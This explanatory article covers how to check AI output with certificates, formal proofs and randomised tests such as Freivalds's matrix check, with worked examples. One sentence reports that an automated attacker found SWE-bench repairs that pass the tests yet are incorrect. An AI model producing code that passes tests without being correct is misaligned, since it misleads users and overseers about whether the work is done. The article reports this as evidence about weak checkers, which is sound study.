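# Checking AI-generated answers cheaply: certificates, proofs and property-based testing

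## Pairing an unreliable generator with a checker

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, quickly produce answers, programs and mathematical proofs, some of which are wrong. Reading the output is a poor way to find the errors, because a wrong answer usually looks about as plausible as a right one. An alternative is to leave the model as it is and have a separate procedure accept or reject each answer. The consulting mathematician Cook (2025) argues in *Automation and Validation* that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if someone can tell which 10% is wrong.

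The idea is older than language models. Blum and Kannan proposed "program checking" for programs that nobody could prove correct. As Mori and Itoh restate the definition, the checker examines a program's output on one input. It very probably accepts the output if the program is correct, and very probably reports an error if that output is wrong. Acceptance doesn't establish that the program is right on other inputs. Gyurova (2015), in *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms*, applied a similar idea to hardware, using a slower, dependable computer to check the results of one that runs beyond its rated speed and occasionally corrupts them.

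### The loop

The arrangement starts with a task and a specification, which defines what counts as a correct answer. A generator, here an AI system, proposes a candidate answer, and a checker accepts or rejects it. The checker can be a few lines of code, a suite of tests, a program that verifies proofs, another language model or a person.

The system gives the user any candidate that the checker accepts. After a rejection, it can prompt the generator to start again or to repair the failed candidate using a description of the fault. If no candidate passes after a set number of attempts, the system should return no answer, because a system that must always return something will sometimes return a candidate that failed its check.

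*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop of this kind for planning problems. A language model proposes a plan, several external "critics" test it, and a controller combines their feedback into the next prompt. The feedback can range from "No, try again" to a list of everything wrong with the plan. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) uses a version of the loop for travel planning, which ran until every critic accepted the plan or ten rounds had passed.

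Their results come from models now far out of date, but they show well how such a loop fails. On Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, the loop solved 82% of problems within 15 rounds. On a version that disguised the names of the objects and actions, it solved only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan. Every plan the system returned had still passed VAL, a program that checks plans against a formal model of the puzzle, so when the system failed, it usually gave no answer rather than a wrong one.

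### A small example

One way to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 is to divide it by hand by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The first prime that divides it exactly is 89, the 24th prime, so the search takes 24 divisions. Checking the proposed answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication.

Suppose the generator first proposes 87 × 99. The product is 8,613, not 8,633, so the checker rejects it. The mistake has used one multiplication plus whatever computation the generator did. The generator then proposes 89 × 97 and the checker accepts. The verdict would be the same whether the numbers came from a capable model, a lucky guess or a person trying to mislead the user.

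The generator's reliability still affects speed. If each attempt is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the loop needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which is 2 when *p* = 0.5 and 100 when *p* = 0.01. The accepted answer is equally correct in both cases. If attempts are limited, the loop also refuses more often with a weaker generator. At *p* = 0.1 and ten attempts, the chance that nothing passes is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%.

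Assuming that attempts are independent is optimistic, since a model with a fixed misconception may give the same wrong answer however many times it retries. For plans, Kambhampati and colleagues similarly attribute the guarantee of correctness to the external critics, and the chance of finding a plan at all to what the model proposes.

### False accepts and false rejects

Multiplying the two numbers is a perfect check for this task. Many checkers are worse, and they can be worse in two directions.

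Suppose a generator is asked to factor 8,633. A checker that multiplies only the last digits accepts 87 × 99, because 7 × 9 = 63 ends in 3, as 8,633 does. Accepting a wrong candidate is called a false accept. A checker that compares the generator's text with a stored answer, "89 × 97", rejects the correct candidate "97 × 89", which is a false reject. A checker is sound if it never makes a false accept and complete if it never makes a false reject, so the last-digit checker is complete but unsound, while the stored-text checker is sound but incomplete.

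A false reject only wastes effort, because the loop continues and the generator may well write the factors in the other order next time. After a false accept, the loop stops and the user receives 87 × 99 with the same approval as a correct answer. Gyurova therefore treats soundness as essential but tolerates some incompleteness, because her system recomputes any rejected result on the dependable machine.

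That tolerance relies on a dependable machine to fall back on, which users of AI systems often lack. If the generator always writes the larger factor first, the stored-text checker will reject every correct answer, and the loop will end in refusal even though the generator solved the problem on its first attempt.

Real checkers sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a text-matching checker that rejects "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". It also reports an audit of about 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, most often rejected because of language, formatting or notation. Test suites for programs tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong code. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair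 that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

Completeness is hard to achieve because a checker must recognise every valid answer, whereas a generator needs to find only one. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 language models write checking programs for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones.

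In the records that the researchers analysed more closely, at least 87.9% of the false rejects came from programs that rejected every solution, good or bad. One of these programs, for a banking task, rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations omitted a harmless look-up. A high rate of caught errors is therefore weak evidence that a checker works until someone has also confirmed that it accepts correct answers, preferably in more than one form.

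Terminology varies in the literature. Many authors write "verifier" for "checker", and "false positive" and "false negative" for "false accept" and "false reject". "Sound" and "complete" are easier to misread. Smaragdakis explains in *From Soundiness to Soundness* that an analysis is sound when its claims are true, so the meaning depends on what is claimed. A tool that certifies programs as free of bugs is sound if it misses no bug, but a tool that reports bugs is sound if every bug it reports is real. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier* accordingly uses "complete" for a verifier that finds every fault and "sound" for one that finds only faults, the reverse of Gyurova's usage.

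### Three questions that are easy to run together

A checker tests only whether an answer meets the specification. An answer that passes may still not be useful, because the specification may not match what the user wants. The check may also take more work than producing the answer another way.

Formal proof gives the most reliable verdicts of that kind. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the author writes a proof in a formal language and a program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that it does no harm if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and force a retry. Cook grants that a proof assistant could contain a bug, but thinks it far more likely that the user is trying to prove the wrong thing.

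Proving the wrong thing is a failure of the specification. If the factoring example left out the words "both greater than 1", 1 × 8,633 would be correct, and a sound checker would have to accept this useless answer. A better generator or a more careful checker would not help.

Cook found a more serious case while looking into collision-avoidance software for drones. Engineers had formally verified the software, but only for objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, conditions in which aircraft would have little need for collision avoidance.

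Even in mathematics, where statements look precise, someone has to check that the formal statement is the right one. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

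The caution was reasonable because Aristotle's proof, though correct, was of a weaker version of the problem. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao, who noted that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

Errors of this sort can enter at several points. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of formally stated open problems, sorts them into mistranslations of clear statements, statements that lacked detail, and statements that were not what their author intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a benchmark problem that asked for an inequality and the cases where equality holds. The Lean version contained only the inequality, so a valid proof of it leaves the equality cases unanswered.

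The same bad output can result from a faulty checker or a faulty specification, and each needs a different fix. In Gyurova's sorting example, a checker that tests only whether the output is in order accepts 1, 2, 4 as the sorted version of 1, 5, 2. If the specification requires the original numbers in order, the checker is unsound and needs another test. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, the checker is sound and the specification needs rewriting.

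How hard it is to write a specification depends on the subject. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, describes writing specifications as routine in automated controller design. It offers no easy way to formalise the requirement that a chatbot never give "harmful" advice, because the harm may depend on many facts about the world and people disagree about the edge cases.

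The loop is not worth using to factor 8,633. A computer can find the factors with twenty-four divisions, which take far less time than one call to a language model. The comparison changes as the numbers grow. Cook points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that, for the product of two 1,000-digit primes, checking proposed factors takes a split second while finding them is practically impossible.

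For other tasks, checking an answer never becomes much easier than producing one. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Using a second language model as the checker may not solve this problem. In *LLM’s Verification Problem*, Yang (2026) calls that design circular when checking is almost as hard as solving, because it is unclear how much credibility the second model adds.

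### What acceptance establishes

Checks also differ in how much assurance they give when a candidate passes. A proof gives the most because it shows that the candidate meets the specification in every case the specification covers. A bound on the probability of error gives less because it only limits how often a wrong candidate can pass. Evidence from samples gives the least because it shows only that the candidate did not fail in the cases tried.

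Multiplying 89 by 97 is among the strongest checks because it fully settles a small question. The best certificates are also in this group. A certificate is extra data delivered with an answer so that a simple program can confirm it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a finer scale, from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and property-based testing, which checks a general condition on many random inputs, is at level 3. A sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, as is formal proof, where the bound is zero. Level 10 is only for proofs short enough for a person to read and check.

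A language model's opinion of a candidate has no such guarantee, so relying on it can only be justified by the model's record of judging other candidates. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested models as checkers and found that their verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where they lacked the knowledge to judge the answers.

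## Certificates: solutions that are hard to find and quick to check

Many problems are like the factoring example, where a solution may take a long search to find but very little work to check. Computer scientists group them in a class called NP, which is defined only by how quickly a solution can be checked.

### The class NP

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a fast program can check. "Short" and "fast" mean that the certificate's length and the program's running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube, which is called polynomial growth. The program must accept at least one certificate when the true answer is "yes" and reject every certificate when it is "no".

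Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The certificate is a list of 300 names, and the checker confirms that the two people in each of the 44,850 pairs are friends. No known method finds such a group significantly faster than trying every set of 300 users.

The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a formula whose variables can be true or false. The formula consists of clauses, each of which lists alternatives, and at least one alternative in every clause must hold. The question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. Here is a small formula with four variables:

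1. *a* or *b* or *c*
2. (not *a*) or *b* or *c*
3. *b* or (not *c*)
4. (not *b*) or (not *c*)
5. (not *b*) or *c* or *d*
6. (not *a*) or (not *d*)

Four variables have 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible assignments, and only one satisfies every clause: *a* false, *b* true, *c* false, *d* true. Finding it by trial and error may take all 16 attempts, but checking it takes one pass over the clauses. Setting *b* to true satisfies the first three clauses, *c* to false the fourth, *d* to true the fifth, and *a* to false the sixth.

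A formula with *n* variables has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible assignments. For 100 variables that is about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. If the formula has 400 clauses of three alternatives each, checking one assignment takes at most 1,200 look-ups.

In practice, though, the problem is often easier than blind search suggests, because programs called SAT solvers draw conclusions from the clauses as they go. In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, Namjoshi and Zuck describe three decades of remarkable progress with these solvers, but nobody has found a method that is fast on every formula.

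Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, either. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP was still an open problem in early December 2026, though most computer scientists believe the two differ, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). A fast method for SAT would also give fast methods for the friendship problem and tens of thousands of others, because each of these problems can be translated into any other.

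AI has recently made progress on a problem related to P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for it. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson's feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", but Computational Complexity advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

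Whether P equals NP matters less than it may seem to someone deciding whether to check AI output. A proof that P ≠ NP would show that some formulas are hard for any method, but not that a particular user's formula is one of them. A proof that P = NP might not supply a method fast enough to use, as Basu and Sabin note. It is still a conjecture that finding solutions is harder than checking them for NP in general, but there are many problems for which people have searched for a fast method and failed to find one.

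### Programs that supply their own evidence

A satisfying assignment is its own certificate. Often, though, an answer can't be checked on its own, and the program has to supply something extra. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys more than 100 algorithms that do this. An ordinary program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*. A certifying program also returns a witness *w* (another name for a certificate), and a simple checker examines *x*, *y* and *w* together. If the checker accepts, *y* is correct for that *x*, even if the program has bugs.

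The idea became a design rule after a bug in LEDA, a software library that Mehlhorn and Näher developed. LEDA included a test of whether a graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) can be drawn with no lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that had failed the test, along with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. The published algorithm was correct, but LEDA's code for it contained a mistake that took days to find. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way that its users can easily check.

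Two-colouring is the survey's first example. Suppose a host wants to seat five guests at two tables, but Ann refuses to sit with Ben, Ben with Cal, Cal with Dee, and Dee with Eve. The host learns little from a bare "yes, it can be done". A seating plan with Ann, Cal and Eve at one table and Ben and Dee at the other is a witness, and the host can check it by making sure it separates each of the four pairs.

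If Ann and Eve quarrel too, no seating plan works, and the witness is the loop Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee, Eve and back to Ann. Guests around the loop must alternate between tables, which is impossible with an odd number of them. The checker only has to confirm that each quarrel in the loop is real, that the loop closes and that its length is odd.

A small change to the usual algorithm produces both kinds of witness. The program seats one guest, puts everyone who quarrels with that guest at the other table, and repeats this for each newly seated guest, recording whose placement determined whose. If two quarrelling guests end up at the same table, the program traces both placements back until the trails meet. The two trails and the quarrel between these guests form an odd loop. To check this result, the host needs to know only that an odd loop makes seating impossible, not that every impossible case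 contains one.

The greatest common divisor shows how a witness can fix an unsound check. Suppose a program is asked for the largest number that divides both 252 and 198, and it returns 6. A checker that tests only whether 6 divides both numbers will accept this wrong answer. Testing every larger candidate would catch the error but repeat much of the work.

Given 252 and 198, the extended version of Euclid's algorithm returns 18 and the coefficients 4 and −5, which satisfy 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. It finds the coefficients by tracking its remainders: 54 = 252 − 198, then 36 = 198 − 3 × 54, then 18 = 54 − 36. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. Since 18 divides both, it is the greatest common divisor. No whole-number coefficients would produce the wrong answer 6, because every such combination of 252 and 198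 is a multiple of 18.

A witness can also fix the sorting check that looks only at the order of the output. Namjoshi and Zuck's sorting certificate records the original position of each item in the output. A checker can use these positions to confirm in one pass that the program has not lost or altered any items.

### Moving trust to the checker

The form of a certificate depends on the problem, not on the program that solves it. As Namjoshi and Zuck point out, one sorting checker therefore works for every sorting program. It would work equally well for a language model. The user then has to trust only a small checker instead of a large program that nobody has proved correct.

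A checker can be much shorter than the program it checks. In LEDA, the code that tests whether a graph can be drawn without crossings has 900 lines, and its checkers have 130. Another LEDA program finds the largest set of pairs of connected points in a graph, with no point in more than one pair. It has 280 lines, and its checker has 26.

*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the pairing problem with a dating service that wants to arrange as many dates as possible without putting any client on two dates. The certificate, or witness, gives each client a numerical label. Every possible date must either include a client labelled 1 or join two clients who share a label of 2 or more. Each client labelled 1 can be on at most one date, and a group who share a higher label can form at most half as many dates as it has members, rounded down. Adding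 these limits gives an upper limit on the total number of dates, so a schedule that reaches it is the best possible.

An earlier published version of the checker did not check whether any client appeared twice. For example, if one client is compatible with two others who are not compatible with each other, only one date is possible. Labelling the two others 1 and the middle client 0 gives a ceiling of two. A schedule that books the middle client with both of the others reaches that ceiling, so the faulty checker would accept it.

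Alkassar and colleagues dealt with this risk by using verification software to prove the checker correct. They proved that the program accepts exactly the cases that meet the stated conditions, that these conditions guarantee a largest set of pairs, and that the data in memory correspond to the mathematical objects in the theorem. Mehlhorn recalls in the slides *Certifying Algorithms* that until 2011 the answer to "Who checks the checker?" was that checkers are "so simple."

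Proving a checker correct can take much less work than proving the original program correct. Namjoshi and Zuck compare two efforts on the same kind of step in a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. Proving a 1,000-line implementation correct took about 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year. Making an implementation produce certificates took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. Certificates give a narrower guarantee, since they cover only the translations that the compiler actually performs and the checker accepts.

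A rejection is also less informative than an acceptance, because the fault may lie in the output or only in the certificate. If an AI system solves a problem but garbles the certificate, the checker will reject a correct answer.

McConnell and colleagues prove that any program with a fixed procedure can, in principle, be made certifying with little loss of speed. Their general construction has little practical use because its witness includes a formal proof that the whole program is correct, and certificates are meant to avoid the need for such a proof. Researchers still have to find a convenient witness for each problem, and they haven't found one for some problems.

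### Proving that nothing better exists

Checking that a solution is allowed is usually much easier than checking that it is the best. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Adding up the distances on a 900-kilometre tour proves that a tour of at most 900 kilometres exists, but doesn't show whether there is a shorter one.

For some optimisation problems, we can answer that question with a second certificate. The best-known are linear programs, where the quantity to maximise and all the limits are sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. Suppose a workshop earns 3 per chair and 4 per table. A chair takes one hour and one plank, a table takes one hour and two planks, and the workshop has 10 hours and 14 planks. Making six chairs and four tables uses all the hours and planks and earns 34.

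To show that no plan earns more, let *x* be the number of chairs and *y* the number of tables. The limits are *x* + *y* ≤ 10 for hours and *x* + 2*y* ≤ 14 for planks. Doubling the first limit and adding the second gives 3*x* + 4*y* ≤ 34. The left side is the workshop's income, so every permitted plan earns at most 34. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate, and checking it takes a few lines of arithmetic.

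Finding the multipliers is itself a linear program, called the dual. The strong duality theorem guarantees that, if both programs have permitted solutions, some pair of solutions gives the same value. The theorem is hard to prove, but the user doesn't need it to check a particular pair. In practice, solvers work with rounded numbers, so the two values may not match exactly. McConnell and colleagues describe a remedy in which the solver outputs which limits and variables determine its solution, and a checker recomputes it in exact fractions.

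This certificate may not prove that an answer is optimal when the answer must consist of all-or-nothing choices. A tour either uses a road or doesn't, but the linear program for the travelling salesman problem also allows solutions that use half a road. Its best value is therefore a lower bound on the length of every tour, and may be less than the length of the shortest one. In a six-city example from the survey, the bound is 9 and the shortest tour is 10.

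The usual way to close the gap is to split the problem into cases. In the six-city example, one case covers the tours that use a particular road and the other covers the rest. The bound is 10 in both cases, which proves that the tour is the shortest. Applegate and colleagues used this approach to certify an optimal tour of 85,900 cities. But the number of cases can grow exponentially, and no known certificate of optimality stays short for every set of cities.

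### Proving that no solution exists

The definition of NP promises a short certificate only for "yes". Two-colouring happens to have one for "no" as well, the odd loop, but nobody knows a short certificate for every unsatisfiable formula. The usual substitute is a step-by-step proof. Adding a seventh clause, "*a* or (not *d*)", to the formula above rules out its only solution. The proof combines two clauses at a time:

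- Clauses 1 and 2 give "*b* or *c*", since *a* can make only one of them true.
- That result and clause 3 give *b*.
- *b* and clause 4 give "not *c*".
- *b* and clause 5 give "*c* or *d*", which with "not *c*" gives *d*.
- Clauses 6 and 7 give "not *d*", which contradicts *d*.

Each step in a proof of unsatisfiability is easy to check, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. If every unsatisfiable formula had a proof of polynomial length, then "no" answers to every problem in NP would have short certificates, and NP would equal coNP. Whether NP = coNP is another open question.

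The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows how long such a proof can get. The problem is to divide the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup> = *c*<sup>2</sup>, such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is impossible. A division exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Recording the division that works takes one bit per number, or less than a kilobyte in total, while the proof that none exists up to 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes.

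The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. The researchers published a 68-gigabyte compressed certificate, from which anyone with enough computing power can rebuild the full proof.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a later check of the same result with a formally verified checker. Solving the problem again took 508 processor-days, converting the proof into a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608, about five times as much as solving. After this check, the result no longer depended on the solver or the converter being free of bugs, though it still depended on someone having translated the original question into a formula correctly.

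### A counterexample found with AI

In July 2026, AI helped to produce a certificate for a question that had been open since 1939. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn *n* numbers into *n* new numbers using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant is a formula built from its derivatives that measures how the map stretches volume near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible nearby, meaning that it sends points close together to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

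Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on the social network X that the conjecture is false. Alpöge had found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. The map turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three new numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)<sup>3</sup>*z* + *y*<sup>2</sup>(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)<sup>2</sup>*z* + 3*xy*<sup>2</sup>(4 + 3*xy*)
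- 2*x* − 3*x*<sup>2</sup>*y* − *x*<sup>3</sup>*z*

Checking it takes two computations. The first is the determinant. The checker differentiates each of the three expressions with respect to *x*, *y* and *z*, arranges the nine results in a square, and multiplies out the determinant. Everything containing a variable cancels, which leaves −2. The cancellation has to happen in the algebra, because finding −2 at a few chosen points would not settle the value elsewhere. (Testing at random points can still give strong evidence, as the next section explains.)

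The second computation shows that the map sends different points to the same place. The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, *xy* = −3/2, so the first new number is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second new number is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. These two points are enough to show that the map cannot be reversed, though a third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also goes there.

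The check requires no knowledge of how Alpöge or Claude found the map. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does it with short Mathematica code. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July. They note that checks in Lean appeared the same day as the announcement.

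Finding the map by blind search would have been much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) calls the verification extremely quick but the map, presented this way, a "massive miracle". The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree up to 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and in the determinant all of them must be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

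Tao concludes that brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map. The three expressions together have 360 coefficients to choose, far fewer than the conditions they must meet. Even if each coefficient could take only three values, there would still be more than 10<sup>171</sup> maps to try.

Counting conditions this way shows that a blind search would fail, but it doesn't rule out finding the map by other means, because the right structure can make many conditions hold at once. Later in the post, on the blog What's new, Tao rebuilds the map from such a structure. A typical cubic polynomial in two variables is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one. The product alone does not determine which pair produced it. But if the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common, one can still tell which root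 belongs to which factor after a small change to the product, so the multiplication is reversible nearby. The construction must still be cut down to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao found no completely satisfactory geometric reason why that works.

The same map gives a counterexample in every higher dimension if the extra variables are left unchanged. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructs more counterexamples and verifies the algebra in exact fractions. The conjecture is true in one dimension, and the two-dimensional case was still open in November 2026, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026). A single map and two points could disprove the two-dimensional case, but proving it would require an argument that covers every map.

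## Random checks that cost less than redoing the computation

Some answers have no convenient certificate. Künnemann (2018), in *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm*, asked whether a certificate could let a deterministic program confirm the product of two *n* by *n* matrices in roughly *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, and left the question open. A checker that makes random choices can do this without a certificate, if its user accepts a tiny chance that it will approve a wrong product.

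### Freivalds's test

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The schoolbook method finds the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the product *AB* by multiplying the numbers in row *i* of *A* by those in column *j* of *B*, pair by pair, and adding the results. For two *n* × *n* matrices, this takes *n* multiplications for each of the *n*<sup>2</sup> entries, or *n*<sup>3</sup> in all, and almost as many additions.

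Suppose a generator claims that *AB* = *C*. In the 1970s the computer scientist Freivalds found a way to check the claim without computing *AB*:

1. Draw a list *r* of *n* numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result, which gives *A*(*Br*).
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two results differ. If they match, start again with a new *r*, and accept after *k* matches.

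*A*(*Br*) equals (*AB*)*r* but takes fewer multiplications to compute, because each of its two steps only multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers, which takes *n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the generator returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. If *r* = (0, 1), then *Br* = (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) = (22, 50), but *Cr* = (22, 51), so the checker rejects *C*. If *r* = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the checker misses the error. Two of the four possible draws, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error.

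No wrong product is more likely than that to pass the check. Alexandrova and Lei (2013) prove this in the lecture notes *CSE525*, using the difference *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one non-zero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. The checker misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero, including entry *i*, which equals *d* × *r<sub>j</sub>* plus a sum *s* that depends on the other numbers in *r*.

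We can treat *r<sub>j</sub>* as drawn last, when *s* is already fixed. Entry *i* is then zero only if *r<sub>j</sub>* = −*s*/*d*. At most one of the values 0 and 1 can equal −*s*/*d*, so the chance of a miss is at most 1/2. The rounds use independent draws, so *k* rounds all miss with probability at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

The test is complete, meaning that a correct product passes every round. In exact arithmetic, a mismatch therefore proves that *C* is wrong, so there is no point in rerunning the check.

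### What it costs

For *n* = 10,000, schoolbook multiplication of two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> additions and multiplications. Each round of the check multiplies a matrix by a list three times, and each of these multiplications takes 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> operations. Twenty rounds therefore take 1.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations, 0.6% of the work of multiplying the matrices, and miss a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

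Recomputing a random sample of entries would be much less effective for the same amount of computation. Each entry takes about 20,000 operations, so the check would cover 600,000 of the 100 million entries and miss a single wrong entry 99.4% of the time. Freivalds's test does better because every entry of *C* contributes to *Cr* in about half of the draws of *r*.

Another fast check combines two methods. Künnemann gives a method without randomness that detects up to *n* wrong entries in roughly *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. If more than *n* entries are wrong, recomputing about *n* random entries has a good chance of finding a wrong one. Without randomness, errors are hard to detect when there are many of them and they cancel one another. In 2018, the fastest known way to rule out every error with certainty was to compute *AB* and compare it with the claimed product.

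Each round is more likely to catch an error if the random numbers come from a wider range. If the checker draws each number in *r* from 2<sup>20</sup> possible values, at most one of them can hide the error, so a single round gives the same bound as twenty rounds of zeros and ones. The single round takes 6 × 10<sup>8</sup> operations, though on longer numbers.

UC Davis' *Lecture 10* draws random real numbers between 0 and 1. Mascagni, Ji and Li draw them from a bell curve, with large matrices and error-prone hardware in mind. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product would then pass with probability zero. Computers round real numbers, so a practical checker must allow small differences and will miss errors below its tolerance.

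### Multiplication can't catch up

*Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* describes the check's running time of roughly *n*<sup>2</sup> as essentially the best possible, since the matrices contain that many numbers. Until recently, though, it was possible that multiplication would become almost as fast.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of *n* that the number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices can approach as *n* grows. Strassen showed in 1969 that it is below the schoolbook value of 3, with a method that takes about *n*<sup>2.81</sup> operations, and by 2024 the best known upper bound was about 2.371. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, in which case the random check would have no lasting advantage in the exponent.

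On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). An *n*<sup>2</sup> check therefore takes less computation than any method of multiplying sufficiently large matrices by arithmetic on their entries, and the gap widens as *n* grows. The exponent is also proved in Lean, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that an outside rebuild of the Lean proof passed two separate proof-checking programs.

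OpenAI's manuscript also gives a lower bound of *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions for every size from *n* = 2 upwards, not counting additions. For *n* = 10,000, that is 500 million. One round of Freivalds's test with the wider range of random numbers takes 3*n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications, or 300 million, which is fewer than any exact method could use. By the same arithmetic, this is true for every *n* above 1,296.

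In practice, the check saves far more computation, because no usable method comes near the bound. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructs an explicit algorithm with an exponent as close to 9/4 as desired, but calls it "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous.

### Testing identities at random points

Freivalds's test is a special case of a more general method, which checks whether two polynomials are the same by evaluating both at a random point and comparing the results. If the polynomials are different, the test misses this only when the point is a zero of their difference.

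A non-zero polynomial of degree *d* in one variable has at most *d* zeros. A checker that draws a point uniformly at random from a finite set *S* therefore hits a zero with probability at most *d*/|*S*|. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this bound to any number of variables, where *d* is the total degree (the largest sum of exponents in any term) and the checker draws a value for each variable independently from *S*.

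The extension needs an argument because a polynomial in several variables can have infinitely many zeros. For example, *xy* is zero whenever *x* or *y* is. We can group the terms by powers of the last variable and call the highest power *m*. The coefficient of that power is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most *d* − *m* in the other variables. If the lemma holds for those variables, their random values make this coefficient zero with probability at most (*d* − *m*)/|*S*|. Otherwise, a polynomial of degree *m* in the last variable remains, and the random value of that variable is one of its zeros with probability at most *m*/|*S*|. The two bounds add up to *d*/|*S*|.

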